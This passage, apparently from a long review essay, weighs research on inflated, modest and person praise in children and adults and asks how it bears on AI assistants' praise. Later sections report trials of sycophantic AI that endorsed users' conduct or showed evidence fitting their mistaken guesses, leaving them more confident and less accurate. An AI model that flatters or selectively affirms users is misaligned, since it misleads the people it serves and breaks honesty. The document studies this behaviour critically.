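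Parents rated 13 statements modelled on the psychiatric criteria for substance use disorder. For example, "My child needs more and more praise to feel good" corresponds to tolerance, and "My child would like to be less dependent on praise" corresponds to the wish to cut down. The researchers counted a statement as true of the child if the parent rated it at least "sort of true". On average, about 3.5 statements met that threshold. Wanting praise was common, but few children had serious problems because of it.

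The researchers then measured effort with a method from research on drugs. Each child saw a red button on a laptop, and pressing the space bar once earned a compliment such as "Well done!" through headphones. The second compliment took two presses, the third four, and so on up to 2,048 for the twelfth. Children could quit at any time after the first. They averaged 95 presses, enough for six compliments and halfway to the seventh. The most persistent child pressed 2,203 times and earned eleven.

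Children with higher praise addiction scores pressed more (*p* < .001). In the fitted model, a child one standard deviation higher on the scale pressed about 67% more often. Yet these children didn't report wanting compliments more than others did. Children high in narcissism, who feel superior and entitled, reported stronger cravings but made no extra effort. People's stated desire for praise may therefore differ from the effort they will make to get it, so a preferences menu may not settle the matter.

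Children with higher praise addiction scores had somewhat lower self-esteem (*r* = −.16), but the link accounted for less than 3% of the variation and was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for running several tests. Self-esteem was practically unrelated to how often children pressed the button (*r* = −.01). So the study doesn't support the idea that people with low self-esteem in general can't help chasing praise.

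Brummelman and colleagues' study of children has other limits as an argument about assistants. The children could earn only praise, so some may have kept pressing out of curiosity, and the study didn't test whether they would have worked as hard for sweets. The compliments were also brief and uninflated. Research on adults and chatbots doesn't yet fill the gap. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots but did not show a distinct behavioural addiction. A few users may well lose control over how much reassurance they seek. That would justify helping them, but it is a poor reason to take the choice away from everyone else.

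### Who would change the setting

A more practical objection is that the people who would benefit most from modest praise may be the least likely to ask for it. Someone who puts off the next letter because of inflated praise may not connect the two, and so have no reason to look in the settings. A person who already expects to fail may also be afraid to choose "be critical". The Reddit discussions offer some support for this objection, since people with low self-esteem were among those who valued validation. But the discussions don't show how such people use the settings, and posters on a ChatGPT forum probably know more about custom instructions than most users do.

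The default therefore matters a great deal. In the earlier estimate for 1,000 children, inflated praise for all would discourage 97 and modest praise for all would leave 309 without encouragement. Suppose they were users with a setting, and that people changed it only when the other wording suited them better. If 10% of the insecure group and 30% of the confident group did so, the results would be:

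| Default | Discouraged | Missing out on encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated, with a setting | 87 | 0 |
| Modest, with a setting | 0 | 216 |

If users can choose how much praise they get, modest praise is the better default for anyone who thinks discouraging a person is more than about 2.5 times as bad as failing to encourage one. Without that choice, the threshold is 3.2. Confident users can change the setting to regain some of the encouragement they lose under a modest default, while insecure users avoid the risk without having to change anything.

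That advantage depends on insecure users keeping the modest default. If a fifth of them turned the praise up because they liked it, about 19 would be discouraged, and the threshold would return to roughly 3.2. A developer could explain the possible effect next to the setting and ask again after a few weeks whether the user still wants it. Locking the setting for people who seem insecure would protect more of them, but only by overriding adults who had read the explanation and still wanted the praise.

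## How well the praise findings have held up

The arguments for fitted praise and for a modest default both depend on the drawing experiment's results being sound. Its two key slopes were borderline, and results like that often shrink or disappear when retested. Brummelman has since led a second experiment on inflated praise, which supported only part of the original result. The evidence on person praise is older, and it is more disputed because other teams' attempts to replicate it have mostly found small effects or none.

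### Inflated praise in virtual reality

For *Parental praise and children's exploration*, Brummelman, Grapsas and van der Kooij (2022) returned to the NEMO museum and studied 202 children aged 8 to 12, each with a parent. The children wore a virtual reality headset and tried 60 times to copy the same straight line in the air with a handheld controller, without seeing what they had drawn. The line turned green after a success and red after a failure. The computer scored each attempt against the child's own recent ones, so every child failed often.

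The researchers measured how much a child's movement changed after a failure. They call this exploration, because a child who can't see the error has to vary the movement to find one that works. After the 30th attempt, the parent spoke through the child's headphones and, following randomly assigned instructions, said "You did well!", "You did *incredibly* well!" or nothing about the performance.

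Praise again made no difference on average. The table compares the link between self-esteem and behaviour with the one from the drawing experiment. The two outcomes have different scales, so only the signs and *p*-values are comparable.

| Praise | Complex figures chosen, per point of self-esteem | Exploration, per point of self-esteem |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated | +0.65 (*p* = .039) | +0.08 (*p* = .689) |
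| Modest | −0.72 (*p* = .037) | −0.39 (*p* = .033) |
| None | −0.17 (*p* = .645) | +0.25 (*p* = .079) |

Both times, modest praise led children with lower self-esteem to venture more and those with higher self-esteem to venture less. The researchers had predicted only the benefit for less confident children. They suggest that confident children may wonder why others don't see them as positively as they see themselves.

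The result for inflated praise did not recur. In the headset task, self-esteem made almost no difference to how children behaved after "You did *incredibly* well!" The published model implies that, for a child one standard deviation below the mean in self-esteem, modest praise raised exploration by about 0.33 compared with no praise, while inflated praise raised it by only 0.04. For scale, children in the first half of the task varied their movements by 0.39 more after a failure than after a success. For a child one standard deviation above the mean, modest praise lowered exploration by about 0.39 compared with no praise, and by these estimates such children explored most when their parent didn't praise them at all.

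The drawing experiment did not show whether "incredibly beautiful" discouraged insecure children or "beautiful" encouraged them. The virtual reality results suggest that modest praise encourages them. The results do not support the idea that inflated praise is worse than no praise for insecure children, or that it motivates confident ones. If modest praise does encourage insecure people, an assistant that tells a nervous applicant "This is a clear letter" may be doing some good, and a rule against all unsolicited praise, like the one in Huang and colleagues' design code, would prevent that.

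Brummelman and colleagues suggest why inflated praise might have done no harm here. The task was new and other people were watching, so insecure children may already have been too anxious for a high standard to make them more anxious. This is possible, but they didn't measure anxiety. The parents also gave process praise, whereas the painter had praised the drawing itself.

Their main statistical test (*p* = .012) also needs careful interpretation, because it compares modest praise with the average of all three groups, not with either of the others alone. The slopes and standard errors allow rough estimates of the separate comparisons. Modest praise differs clearly from no praise (*p* ≈ .005) but less clearly from inflated praise (*p* ≈ .08), and a developer choosing between "clear" and "incredibly clear" needs the second comparison. That difference is in the same direction as in the drawing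 experiment, where the corresponding *p*-value was about .003. Combining the two results gives a *p*-value of roughly .001, if one trusts both and ignores any unpublished failures.

The result held when the researchers excluded 12 cases in which parents had used the wrong words. Perceived sincerity didn't explain it, since children's ratings of their parent's sincerity were unrelated to how much they explored. (The paper describes modest praise as seeming more sincere than no praise, but its printed averages, 2.89 and 3.23 respectively, show the opposite.) The task was too short to show whether exploring more led to better drawing, so "helped" here means only that children tried more variations.

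Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the drawing experiment, with the same painter's note and choice of figures. A replication would need about 64 children per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium difference (*d* = 0.5) between two wordings. If only 9.7% of children have low enough self-esteem for inflated praise to discourage them, researchers would have to recruit about 1,320 children to find the 128 needed, or screen for self-esteem first.

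### Praise for work that failed

Both of those experiments varied the wording of the praise and did not consider the quality of the work. Assistants more often praise work that doesn't deserve it. *Association Between Children's Theory of Mind and Responses to Insincere Praise* (Mizokawa, 2018) came closer to testing that situation. Seventy-two Japanese preschoolers acted out two stories with a puppet that represented them. In each story, the puppet failed to copy a block pattern in time. A puppet teacher made no comment in one story and exclaimed "Great!" in the other.

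The analysis covered the 52 children who had judged their work "not good" when the teacher was silent. After the praise, they reported feeling much better, with average positive answers rising from 0.92 to 2.33 out of 3, and 58% now judged their work good. But the share who would choose a difficult pattern next fell from 73% to 58% (*p* = .01). A user who is told that a weak draft is brilliant might likewise feel better and see less reason to try anything harder.

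The study's design weakens this evidence. The silent story always came first, so some children may have tired of difficult puzzles by the end. Mizokawa chose only children who had rated themselves badly, so any change in their ratings had to be an improvement. The study didn't measure self-esteem, and imagining a puppet's failure may feel quite different from failing.

### Inflated praise at home over time

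In *When Parents' Praise Inflates, Children's Self-Esteem Deflates*, Brummelman, Nelemans and colleagues (2017) looked for the longer-term effects of inflated praise, which a single sentence from a painter or a parent can't show. They observed 120 Dutch parents with their children, aged 7 to 11, and tested whether the parents' praise predicted the children's later self-esteem and narcissism.

One study compared two theories. The first is that inflated praise lowers children's self-esteem by setting standards they can't meet, and the second is that children come to believe the praise and grow narcissistic. Each received some support. Children whose parents inflated their praise more had lower self-esteem later. Inflated praise also predicted higher narcissism, but only in children who had high self-esteem. Modest praise predicted neither outcome.

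This provides the follow-up over time that the 2014 papers lacked, and it suggests that inflated praise may also harm confident users. A child who picks harder figures after hearing their work called "incredibly beautiful" might also come to feel superior to other children after years of such praise.

But the researchers only observed how parents praised, so they can't establish that the praise caused the changes. A child who is falling behind at school may get extra praise from a worried parent and lose self-esteem over the following year, even if the praise has no effect. Parents who give inflated praise may also have other habits that affect the child, such as paying close attention to every result.

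Adjusting for a child's initial self-esteem reduces the problem but can't remove it, because questionnaires are imprecise. In the 2014 study of families at home, the correlation between self-esteem and inflated praise was −.23 and the questionnaire's alpha was .78. With those figures, even if inflated praise had no effect and children's true self-esteem never changed, each standard deviation of inflated praise would still appear to lower the later score by about 0.05 standard deviations after adjusting for the first score. This bias is small, but so are many of the effects in this field. Researchers could test the effect better by coaching a random half of parents to drop words like "incredibly" and then following all the children.

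### Telling children they are smart

The best-known experiments on person praise are the six studies, with 412 American children in total, in Mueller and Dweck's *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (1998). They didn't involve self-esteem. In the largest, 128 pupils aged 10 to 12 worked on three sets of ten visual puzzles, with four minutes for each set. After the first set, the researchers told every child they had done very well. Some then heard "You must be smart at these problems", others heard "You must have worked hard at these problems", and the rest heard nothing more.

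The children then chose what kind of problem they would like to do. Of those praised for intelligence, 67% preferred problems that would let them do well or look smart, compared with 8% of those praised for effort. The second set of problems was much harder, and the experimenter told all the children they had done a lot worse. Those praised for intelligence then enjoyed the problems less than those praised for effort, were less keen to take them home, and blamed their performance more on a lack of ability.

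The third set of problems was as easy as the first. On average, children praised for intelligence solved 0.92 fewer problems than on the first set, children praised for effort solved 1.21 more, and the control group barely changed. The gap between the two praised groups is about 1.3 standard deviations, a very large effect for one sentence of praise. In a separate study of 51 children, Mueller and Dweck measured enjoyment and persistence before any failure and found no difference between the groups.

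### The attempt to repeat it in China

In *Does mindset affect children's ability, school achievement, or response to challenge?*, Li and Bates ran the same procedure with 190 pupils at a primary school in Harbin, China. They left out the control group and gave each kind of praise to 95 children. Children praised for intelligence did worse on the final puzzles, as predicted, but by only 0.24 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the original gap.

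The *p*-value for that difference was .064 in this early version of the paper, subtitled "Three failures to replicate", and .049 in the published version, *You can't change your basic ability, but you work at things* (2019). The two values are practically the same evidence, though only the second is below .05. The failure to replicate was clearer on eight other measures, where the kind of praise had no detectable effect. These included the choice of problems, where Mueller and Dweck had found their 67% and 8%.

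Li and Bates ran two further studies, bringing the total to 624 children. They used harder puzzles, partly because the median child in Harbin had solved every problem in the first set. They also added a third message, that basic ability can't change but hard work gets hard things done. Praise for intelligence again did not harm performance.

Progress Focused's *Growth mindset debunked not so much* (2020) describes a reply by Dweck and her colleague David Yeager, who re-analysed Li and Bates's data in 2019 and argued that the original effect had replicated. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation would be real but would often miss statistical significance and be much too small to match the 1998 claims.

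The Harbin studies were also less able to detect such an effect than Li and Bates thought. They put the chance of detecting a difference of *d* = 0.3 at about 85% in each study. For two groups of 95, the standard formula gives about 54%, or roughly 65% after allowing for their adjustment for initial ability. That power is easily enough to cast doubt on a gap of 1.3 but too low to rule out a small one.

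Culture is another possible explanation. In *The Praise Paradox*, Brummelman and colleagues note that Chinese parents seem to praise sparingly and to emphasize failures more than American parents do. Children in Harbin might therefore interpret an experimenter's compliment differently and be less shocked to hear that they had done badly. But nobody had predicted that the effect would shrink in China, and a later American study didn't find the effect either.

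Much of the argument over Li and Bates's paper is about growth mindset, the belief that ability can develop, and only indirectly about praise. Li and Bates also tested whether children with that belief got better grades, and found no link. The University of Edinburgh's *No benefit in growth mindset theory, study says* quotes a warning against using the growth mindset approach in class. A teacher could accept that warning and still have reason to praise effort ("You worked hard") rather than intelligence ("You're smart").

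### Puzzles over Zoom and "easy" feedback

The later American study came from Bennett-Pierre, Chernuta and colleagues, in *Effects of Praise and "Easy" Feedback on Children's Persistence and Self-Evaluations*. They preregistered their predictions and tested 150 children aged 7 and 8 over Zoom. Each child solved two easy shape puzzles, heard the same feedback after both, and then ran out of time on a hard one. There were five kinds of feedback, with 30 children for each:

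- **Person praise:** a remark that the child must have a talent for puzzles.
- **Process praise:** a remark that the child must have put in a lot of work.
- **Person-easy:** a remark that the puzzle must have been easy "for you".
- **Process-easy:** a remark that turning the pieces and fitting them together must have been easy.
- **Control:** no comment beyond "You finished the puzzle!", which every child heard.

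The researchers included the "easy" remarks because parents often make them. They expected "easy for you" to work like person praise, suggesting that some people find puzzles easy and others don't, and so discouraging children once a puzzle proved hard.

After the failure, the children answered six questions about persistence, such as whether they would pick a hard or an easy puzzle next. They also rated how they felt about the puzzles and their own skill. Person and process praise led to similar persistence (0.59 and 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, *p* = .40). Contrary to the prediction, children given person praise rated themselves slightly higher than those given process praise, but that difference was not significant either (*p* = .33). The two "easy" remarks didn't differ in their effects on persistence or self-evaluation.

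Exploratory tests gave two positive results. Children given process praise were more persistent than the control group (*d* = 0.61, *p* = .022), but the difference was no longer significant after a correction for comparing every pair of groups (*p* = .24). Children told that it must have been easy to rotate and fit the pieces were more likely than the control group to suggest a way of tackling the hard puzzle (*p* = .006). The researchers corrected that test for their six questions, but not for comparing four kinds of feedback with the control group on each question. Correcting for all 24 comparisons would require a *p*-value of about .002.

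The study was too small to detect modest differences reliably. Bennett-Pierre and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a large effect (*d* = 0.80), because earlier work had reported effects of that size. If the true difference between person and process praise were 0.24, a study with groups of 30 would detect it only about 15% of the time. The six questions about persistence also had low internal consistency (alpha = .43), and one unfinished puzzle may not have felt like much of a failure.

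Comparing effect sizes is more informative than counting significant results. The next table shows, in standard deviations, the difference in persistence after failure between children praised for effort and children praised for ability. A positive number means the children praised for effort persisted more. Most of the figures come from the question about taking the problems home, but Bennett-Pierre and colleagues' figure comes from their six questions.

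| Study | Children compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mueller and Dweck, Study 1 | 77 | +1.04 |
| Mueller and Dweck, Study 3 | 59 | +2.13 |
| Mueller and Dweck, Study 5 | 31 | +0.73 |
| Mueller and Dweck, Study 6 | 32 | +0.74 |
| Li and Bates, Study 1 | 190 | −0.25 |
| Bennett-Pierre and colleagues | 60 | +0.22 |

The original team's effects are all large, while the two later ones are small and in opposite directions. Differences in age, country and procedure may explain some of this. The old practice in psychology of publishing small studies mainly when they found an effect may also contribute, because it tends to exaggerate the first estimates.

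Other experiments suggest that the effect varies between children. Corpus and Lepper (2007) gave 93 fourth and fifth graders a puzzle task, followed by a failure. Person praise lowered girls' motivation, while process praise and praise for the product raised it, but praise had few effects on boys. With four kinds of feedback and two sexes, each group had only about 12 children. Among 76 preschoolers, all three kinds of praise raised motivation. Kamins and Dweck found that person praise harmed young children, but those children were role-playing successes and setbacks, not experiencing them.

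The failed replications weaken the general case against person praise, but none of these studies tested whether it is worse for children with low self-esteem. That claim still depends on the 2014 game experiment, particularly on the 55 children who read "you're great" and then lost. That experiment measured shame, which the later studies didn't. Their closest measure was Bennett-Pierre and colleagues' self-evaluations, which showed no harm from person praise.

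### No meta-analysis of kinds of praise

No meta-analysis appears to have compared person with process praise, or inflated with modest praise. By pooling the results of many studies statistically, one could estimate how large these effects are and whether they have been distorted because studies that found no effect went unpublished. Henderlong and Lepper's 2002 review, *The effects of praise on children's intrinsic motivation*, evaluates the studies in prose without pooling their results, and it predates all the work on inflated wording.

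The most closely related meta-analyses don't test whether telling someone "You're smart" does harm. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*, which treats praise as one of several kinds of reward. *Do Growth Mindset Interventions Work?* excluded a study of praise for effort and praise for intelligence because, according to the supplement, the study didn't teach students that ability can change. Its results on growth mindset, favourable or not, therefore can't settle the question.

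The ratings below are judgements based on the number and size of studies and whether separate teams agree. No claim is rated "strong", which would require several large studies by independent teams.

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against or missing | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem changes how children respond to inflated and modest praise | Brummelman and colleagues, drawing experiment: 240 children. Brummelman and colleagues, virtual reality: 192 analysed, same direction, *p* ≈ .08 | No independent replication | Moderate |
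| Modest praise encourages children with low self-esteem | The same two experiments: 240 and 192 | Clear advantage over no praise only in virtual reality | Moderate |
| Inflated praise discourages children with low self-esteem | Drawing experiment, compared with modest praise: 240 | Virtual reality, no harm compared with no praise: 192 | Weak |
| Inflated praise motivates children with high self-esteem | Drawing experiment, compared with modest praise: 240 | Virtual reality, no gain over no praise: 192 | Weak |
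| Inflated praise lowers self-esteem over time | Brummelman, Nelemans and colleagues: 120 families | Observational, so the cause is uncertain | Weak |
| Praise for ability reduces persistence or performance after failure, compared with praise for effort | Mueller and Dweck: 412 in six studies. Corpus and Lepper: girls among 93 pupils | Li and Bates: 624 in three studies, with a small effect on performance in one. Bennett-Pierre and colleagues: 60 of 150 | Weak for a small effect; the original size is doubtful |
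| Person praise causes more shame after failure, especially with low self-esteem | Brummelman and colleagues, game experiment: 313, including 55 who received person praise and lost | No replication found | Weak to moderate |
| "Easy for you" discourages children after failure | None | Bennett-Pierre and colleagues: 60 of 150 | Unsupported |

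## Whether the findings carry over to adults and to machines

All those experiments tested children, and the praise came from a person or from someone posing as one. The cover letter's writer is an adult reading text from software. Adults with low self-esteem do seem to have trouble with praise, but the research on them is mostly about doubt and anxiety, and there is little evidence on whether they go on to choose easier tasks. Most trials of assistants varied whether the assistant agreed with people, which differs from praise because agreeing with someone who thinks their letter is bad is the opposite of praising it.

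### Success that makes adults anxious

Joanne Wood and colleagues reported in 2005 that people with low self-esteem felt more negative emotions than people with high self-esteem after a written exercise about success. That comparison is weak on its own, because people with low self-esteem tend to feel worse in general. A better test compares people with low self-esteem who hear good news about themselves with people who have equally low self-esteem but don't hear such news.

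In *More Than Words*, Marigold, Holmes and Ross (2007) review several experiments of this kind. In some, people took a bogus intelligence test. Among those with low self-esteem, people who were told they had done well became more anxious about whether their family, friends and partners accepted them than people who got neutral feedback or none. In another experiment, being told they were very considerate made people with low self-esteem feel less secure in their relationship and rate it lower. Another found that people with an anxious attachment style, who worry about being unloved, became more pessimistic about their relationship after hearing that their partner saw them as exceptionally warm, attractive and intelligent. Secure people and people with high self-esteem benefited from the same kinds of feedback.

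Positive feedback therefore helped one group of adults and unsettled another, much as "incredibly beautiful" seemed to do with children in the museum. However, the adults reported how secure they felt with people close to them, rather than choosing between a hard task and an easy one. The experiments also compared positive feedback with neutral feedback or none, so they can't show whether modest wording would have been safer. They also don't suggest that insecure people would be better off with criticism. Other research has found that people with low self-esteem prefer success feedback to failure feedback and feel better after it.

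Marigold and colleagues suggest three reasons why good news might unsettle people with low self-esteem. They may worry that success raises others' expectations, which they doubt they can meet. Thinking about a strength may remind them of their faults. They may also take the praise to mean that others will accept them only as long as they keep the praised quality. The first reason matches Brummelman's explanation of the drawing result, and the last matches his idea of conditional regard. These explanations are more plausible because two research groups working with different ages reached similar ones, but neither group had measured them directly.

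### Praise that contradicts a person's view of themselves

William Swann's self-verification theory offers another reason. It holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when that view is unflattering. A person who thinks they write badly may therefore resist being called a superb writer. The review *Eighty phenomena about the self* describes the evidence for this motive as compelling, but it also covers the competing motive of self-enhancement, the wish to think well of oneself. The same person can have both motives, so someone with low self-esteem may want a compliment and then not believe it. According to Marigold and colleagues, people with low self-esteem want their partners to see them much more positively than they see themselves.

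A practical part of the theory is that people with a low opinion of themselves expect more difficulty with someone who overrates them, because that person won't recognise their limitations. If the garden centre's manager thinks the applicant writes superbly, the applicant may be put in charge of the newsletter. An assistant that overrates a user can cause a milder version of this problem by skipping explanations the user needs. But the user can ask for a simpler explanation, which is less embarrassing than admitting a limitation to an employer.

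Wood, Perunovic and Lee (2009), in *Positive self-statements*, tested the effects of self-praise. Among participants with low self-esteem, those who repeated "I'm a lovable person" felt worse than those who did not. Those who focused only on how the statement was true also felt worse than those who considered how it was both true and untrue. Participants with high self-esteem felt slightly better after repeating the statement or focusing on its truth. According to National Geographic's *The peril of positive thinking*, Wood advises using specific statements that are hard to argue with, such as "I choose good gifts for people" instead of "I'm a generous person". By the same reasoning, telling the applicant what the allotment paragraph shows would be better than calling them a gifted writer.

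The result has not replicated well. *On the failure to replicate past findings regarding positive affirmations and self-esteem* (Flynn and Bordieri, 2020) reports two studies with students and others at a university. In the first, with about 225 participants, positive affirmations had no effect on mood or momentary self-esteem compared with no statement, regardless of participants' initial self-esteem. The second, with 237 participants, found no differences between affirmations and writing about one's values. The second study is less informative about harm because both exercises were supposed to help.

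The first study was limited too, because its comparison was small. If a third of its participants counted as having low self-esteem, each group had about 37 of them, which would be enough to detect a medium effect (*d* = 0.5) only a little more than half the time. Still, a popular finding that a larger study failed to reproduce deserves less weight than it usually gets in discussions of praise.

Even if the 2009 result is sound, it may not apply to an assistant's compliments. The four studies in *Self-Esteem Maintenance Processes* (Josephs, Bosson and Jacobs) found signs that people with low self-esteem are less likely to accept positive feedback from themselves than from an outside source. They accepted negative feedback equally readily from either. An insecure applicant who can't convince themselves that the letter is clear might therefore believe someone else who says it is.

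Brotzeller and Gollwitzer (2024), in *Exploring asymmetries in self-concept change after discrepant feedback*, found that people's views of themselves changed more when feedback differed more from those views. This fits poorly with the idea that people dismiss praise that is too far from what they believe. But feedback that was worse than people's self-views had a larger effect than feedback that was better. If that holds for praise from assistants, a rejection from an employer could lower someone's self-view more than a compliment of similar size from an assistant had raised it.

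### Helping someone take in a compliment

Marigold and colleagues also looked for a way to make compliments work. In their first study, 53 undergraduates in romantic relationships recalled a time when their partner had praised something about them. The researchers asked 25 to describe the event concretely, including the partner's exact words, the place and what the couple were wearing. The other 28 explained why their partner admired them, what the compliment meant and why it mattered for the relationship.

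Across three studies, people with low self-esteem who explained the meaning of a compliment came to feel as positive about the compliment, themselves and their relationships as people with high self-esteem did. The effects were still visible two weeks later.

The first study was small, and its follow-up included only 29 people. The researchers also excluded 17 Asian participants after finding that they had lower self-esteem scores, which the researchers thought might reflect a different reading of the questionnaire. They report that including these participants weakened the results, though generally in the same direction. Excluding people after seeing the data makes the evidence less secure, even if the motive was reasonable.

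The finding seems to conflict with Wood's advice to be specific, since the broad interpretation helped and the concrete details did not. Here, though, participants worked out the meaning for themselves, and their partners had actually complimented them, so there was some lasting affection to infer. An assistant could let the applicant work out the meaning too, by asking why the allotment paragraph might impress a manager. But it can't offer lasting affection to infer, because there is no good answer to why a language model admires someone. It could instead help a user think about a compliment from a friend or a former boss.

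### Whether a machine can set a standard

People respond to praise from computers even when they know it is empty. In 1997 B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. The flattered group knew that the compliments had nothing to do with their performance, but they still felt better, thought they had done better and liked the computer more than people who got generic feedback. They reacted much like those who believed the praise was sincere. The experiment varied praise directly, but with only about 14 people per group it was far too small to study differences in self-esteem.

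This suggests that a pep talk a user asks for may be less useless than it first seemed, at least for their mood. The experiment didn't show whether flattered people became afraid of doing worse next time. That fear is central to Brummelman's account of inflated praise, but an assistant seems unlikely to cause it, because it has no stake in the next letter and won't think less of the applicant if the letter is dull. The children in the game experiment also thought an adult was watching. Flattery from an assistant usually has no audience, as Du and colleagues point out, and a disappointed user can close the window.

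But much of what Marigold and colleagues describe doesn't require anyone else to be disappointed. The applicant can adopt "incredibly compelling" as their own standard and fall short of it in private. Praise can also lead the applicant to expect that managers will love the letter, which makes a rejection from a human manager more surprising and perhaps more painful. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could even produce something like disappointment. If it called the first letter incredible and the second good, the user would notice the drop whether or not the software felt anything.

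Only the explanation based on conditional regard clearly requires praise to come from something with a mind, or something the user imagines has one. A modest "You're a good writer" may therefore be less risky from an assistant than from a parent. But users differ in how much they treat assistants as people, and lonely or very young users may do so more than others.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison of human and machine sources. In one experiment, 801 people imagined themselves in a personal conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The researchers told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. People trusted the source more and rated the same text more highly when they believed a person had written it, but the reply changed their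 judgement of their own behaviour by about the same amount either way. The replies concerned who was right in a quarrel, so the result makes it plausible, but doesn't show, that praise such as "incredibly compelling" would set the same standard from an assistant as from a painter.

### What the trials of assistants varied

That experiment was one of three in the paper, which had 2,405 participants in total. In the live chats about real conflicts mentioned earlier, people who received endorsement were about 25% more convinced they were in the right than people who received disapproval, and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. People also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Half of the letters from the sycophantic condition contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 75% of the others.

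Cheng and colleagues tested whether demographics, personality or attitudes to AI changed the effects, and concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible. They don't name self-esteem among the traits they tested. They also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, but the tone had no detectable effect on people's judgements about the conflict. This lends some support to the idea that an assistant can keep a warm tone without changing its verdict, although the verdict in this study wasn't praise.

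Cheng's experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and included no neutral reply. As with the two wordings in the drawing experiment, either reply could have caused the difference. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* used a neutral AI for this reason, and an additional study of 1,099 people in that paper found that one conversation with a sycophantic AI didn't make people blame the other party more or consider that party's perspective less. The study didn't measure exactly the same outcomes as Cheng's, but the contrast suggests that some of the effect in Cheng's experiments came from the chatbot that challenged people.

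The same paper's main experiment lasted three weeks. The researchers recruited 1,400 American adults and analysed data from 1,364. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters. Many of the topics were chosen because the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. All three versions ran on the same GPT-4o model. For the neutral version, the researchers used a second step to remove any validating language that the model had added unprompted.

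By the end, the sycophantic AI group rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (*d* = 0.20). They didn't spend less time with others. They felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives; the gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Feeling understood also grew over the three weeks, although the AI kept no memory between conversations. Users can evidently come to value a machine's response quite quickly, which weakens the argument that its opinion won't matter to them.

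The sycophantic AI affirmed people's views and reasoning. In a shorter study, people felt it gave them more esteem support (*d* = 0.73), which includes recognition of their strengths, so the agreement probably came with some praise. But the researchers didn't vary praise separately. They found no sign that the effects in the three-week trial depended on people's social networks, agreeableness or prior trust in AI. Self-esteem was not among these moderators.

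Even for the traits they did test, the trial could have missed small differences, so an effect that looks similar for everyone may still be worse for some users. If the effect on some outcome were 0.3 standard deviations in one half of users and 0.1 in the other, the trial, with about 340 people in each group, would have detected that difference only about a quarter of the time.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, came closer to varying praise. They begin with a reasoner who makes no logical errors. Suppose a user thinks two rules are equally likely. The narrow rule allows 10 possible examples, and the broad rule allows 100, including those 10. The broad rule is true, but the user guesses the narrow one, and a sycophantic assistant responds with an example that fits the guess. Such an example has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under the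 narrow rule and 1 in 100 under the broad one, so the user's confidence in the wrong rule rises from 50% to 91%. A second such example raises it to 99%. An assistant that picked examples at random from the true rule would have a 90% chance of exposing the mistake with its first example.

The user's only error is to assume that the assistant chose the examples without regard to the guess. Users who had guessed the broad rule would also grow more confident, and Batista and Griffiths prove that the two shifts in belief cancel out on average. Users as a group therefore get no closer to the truth, even though each becomes more confident in their first guess.

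To test this, 557 people tried to discover the rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers were even. After each guess, the AI showed them another set, for three rounds. A typical guess was that the numbers go up by two, which 8-10-12 would seem to confirm and 2-8-14 would refute.

| How the AI behaved | People who found the rule | Change in confidence (out of 100) |
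|---|---|---|
| Showed random sets that fit the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Showed sets that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Showed sets that fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the researchers told the AI to validate people's thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but gave it no instructions about which numbers to show. In that group 11.8% found the rule, more than with the ordinary model, though the difference could easily be chance. It seems that the choice of evidence hurt people most and that making them feel clever did little additional harm. However, the AI in this group mixed praise with agreement, and Batista and Griffiths report no measure of self-esteem.

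| Trial | Participants | What the researchers varied | Praise varied separately? | Self-esteem reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 2,405 in three experiments | Endorsing or criticising the user's conduct | No | No |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, main trial | 1,364 | Affirming the user's views, staying neutral or challenging them | No | No |
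| Batista and Griffiths | 557 | Which evidence the AI showed; in one group, making users feel intelligent | Partly | No |

Praise and agreement could have opposite effects on users with low self-esteem. If an applicant writes "I think this letter is terrible", an assistant that follows the user's beliefs would agree and list faults that support them. On Batista and Griffiths' account, the applicant would grow more certain that they can't write. An assistant that praised the letter would be contradicting the applicant, and might be giving them useful evidence. Evidence that agreement is harmful therefore doesn't show that praise is harmful too. The evidence from Hall and Hart's validating chatbot has the same limitation.

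### Which adolescents preferred the warmer chatbot

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) studied which young users are drawn to affirming language. They showed 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, and one parent of each, two written conversations in which a chatbot advised a pupil whose classmates had ignored their ideas. In the relational version, the chatbot spoke in the first person and promised to be there for the pupil. In the transparent version, it was kind but reminded the pupil that an AI has no feelings.

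The two versions also praised the pupil differently. When the pupil decided to speak up, the relational chatbot called this "super brave" and said it was proud, while the transparent one called the decision "thoughtful". Nobody can tell how much this difference in praise contributed to the results.

Among those who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% of adolescents chose the relational chatbot and 14% the transparent one, compared with 53% and 29% of parents. Adolescents who chose the relational chatbot reported more stress and anxiety than those who chose the transparent one, and their parents rated their family relationships as worse. The two groups didn't differ significantly in symptoms of depression, and the researchers didn't measure self-esteem.

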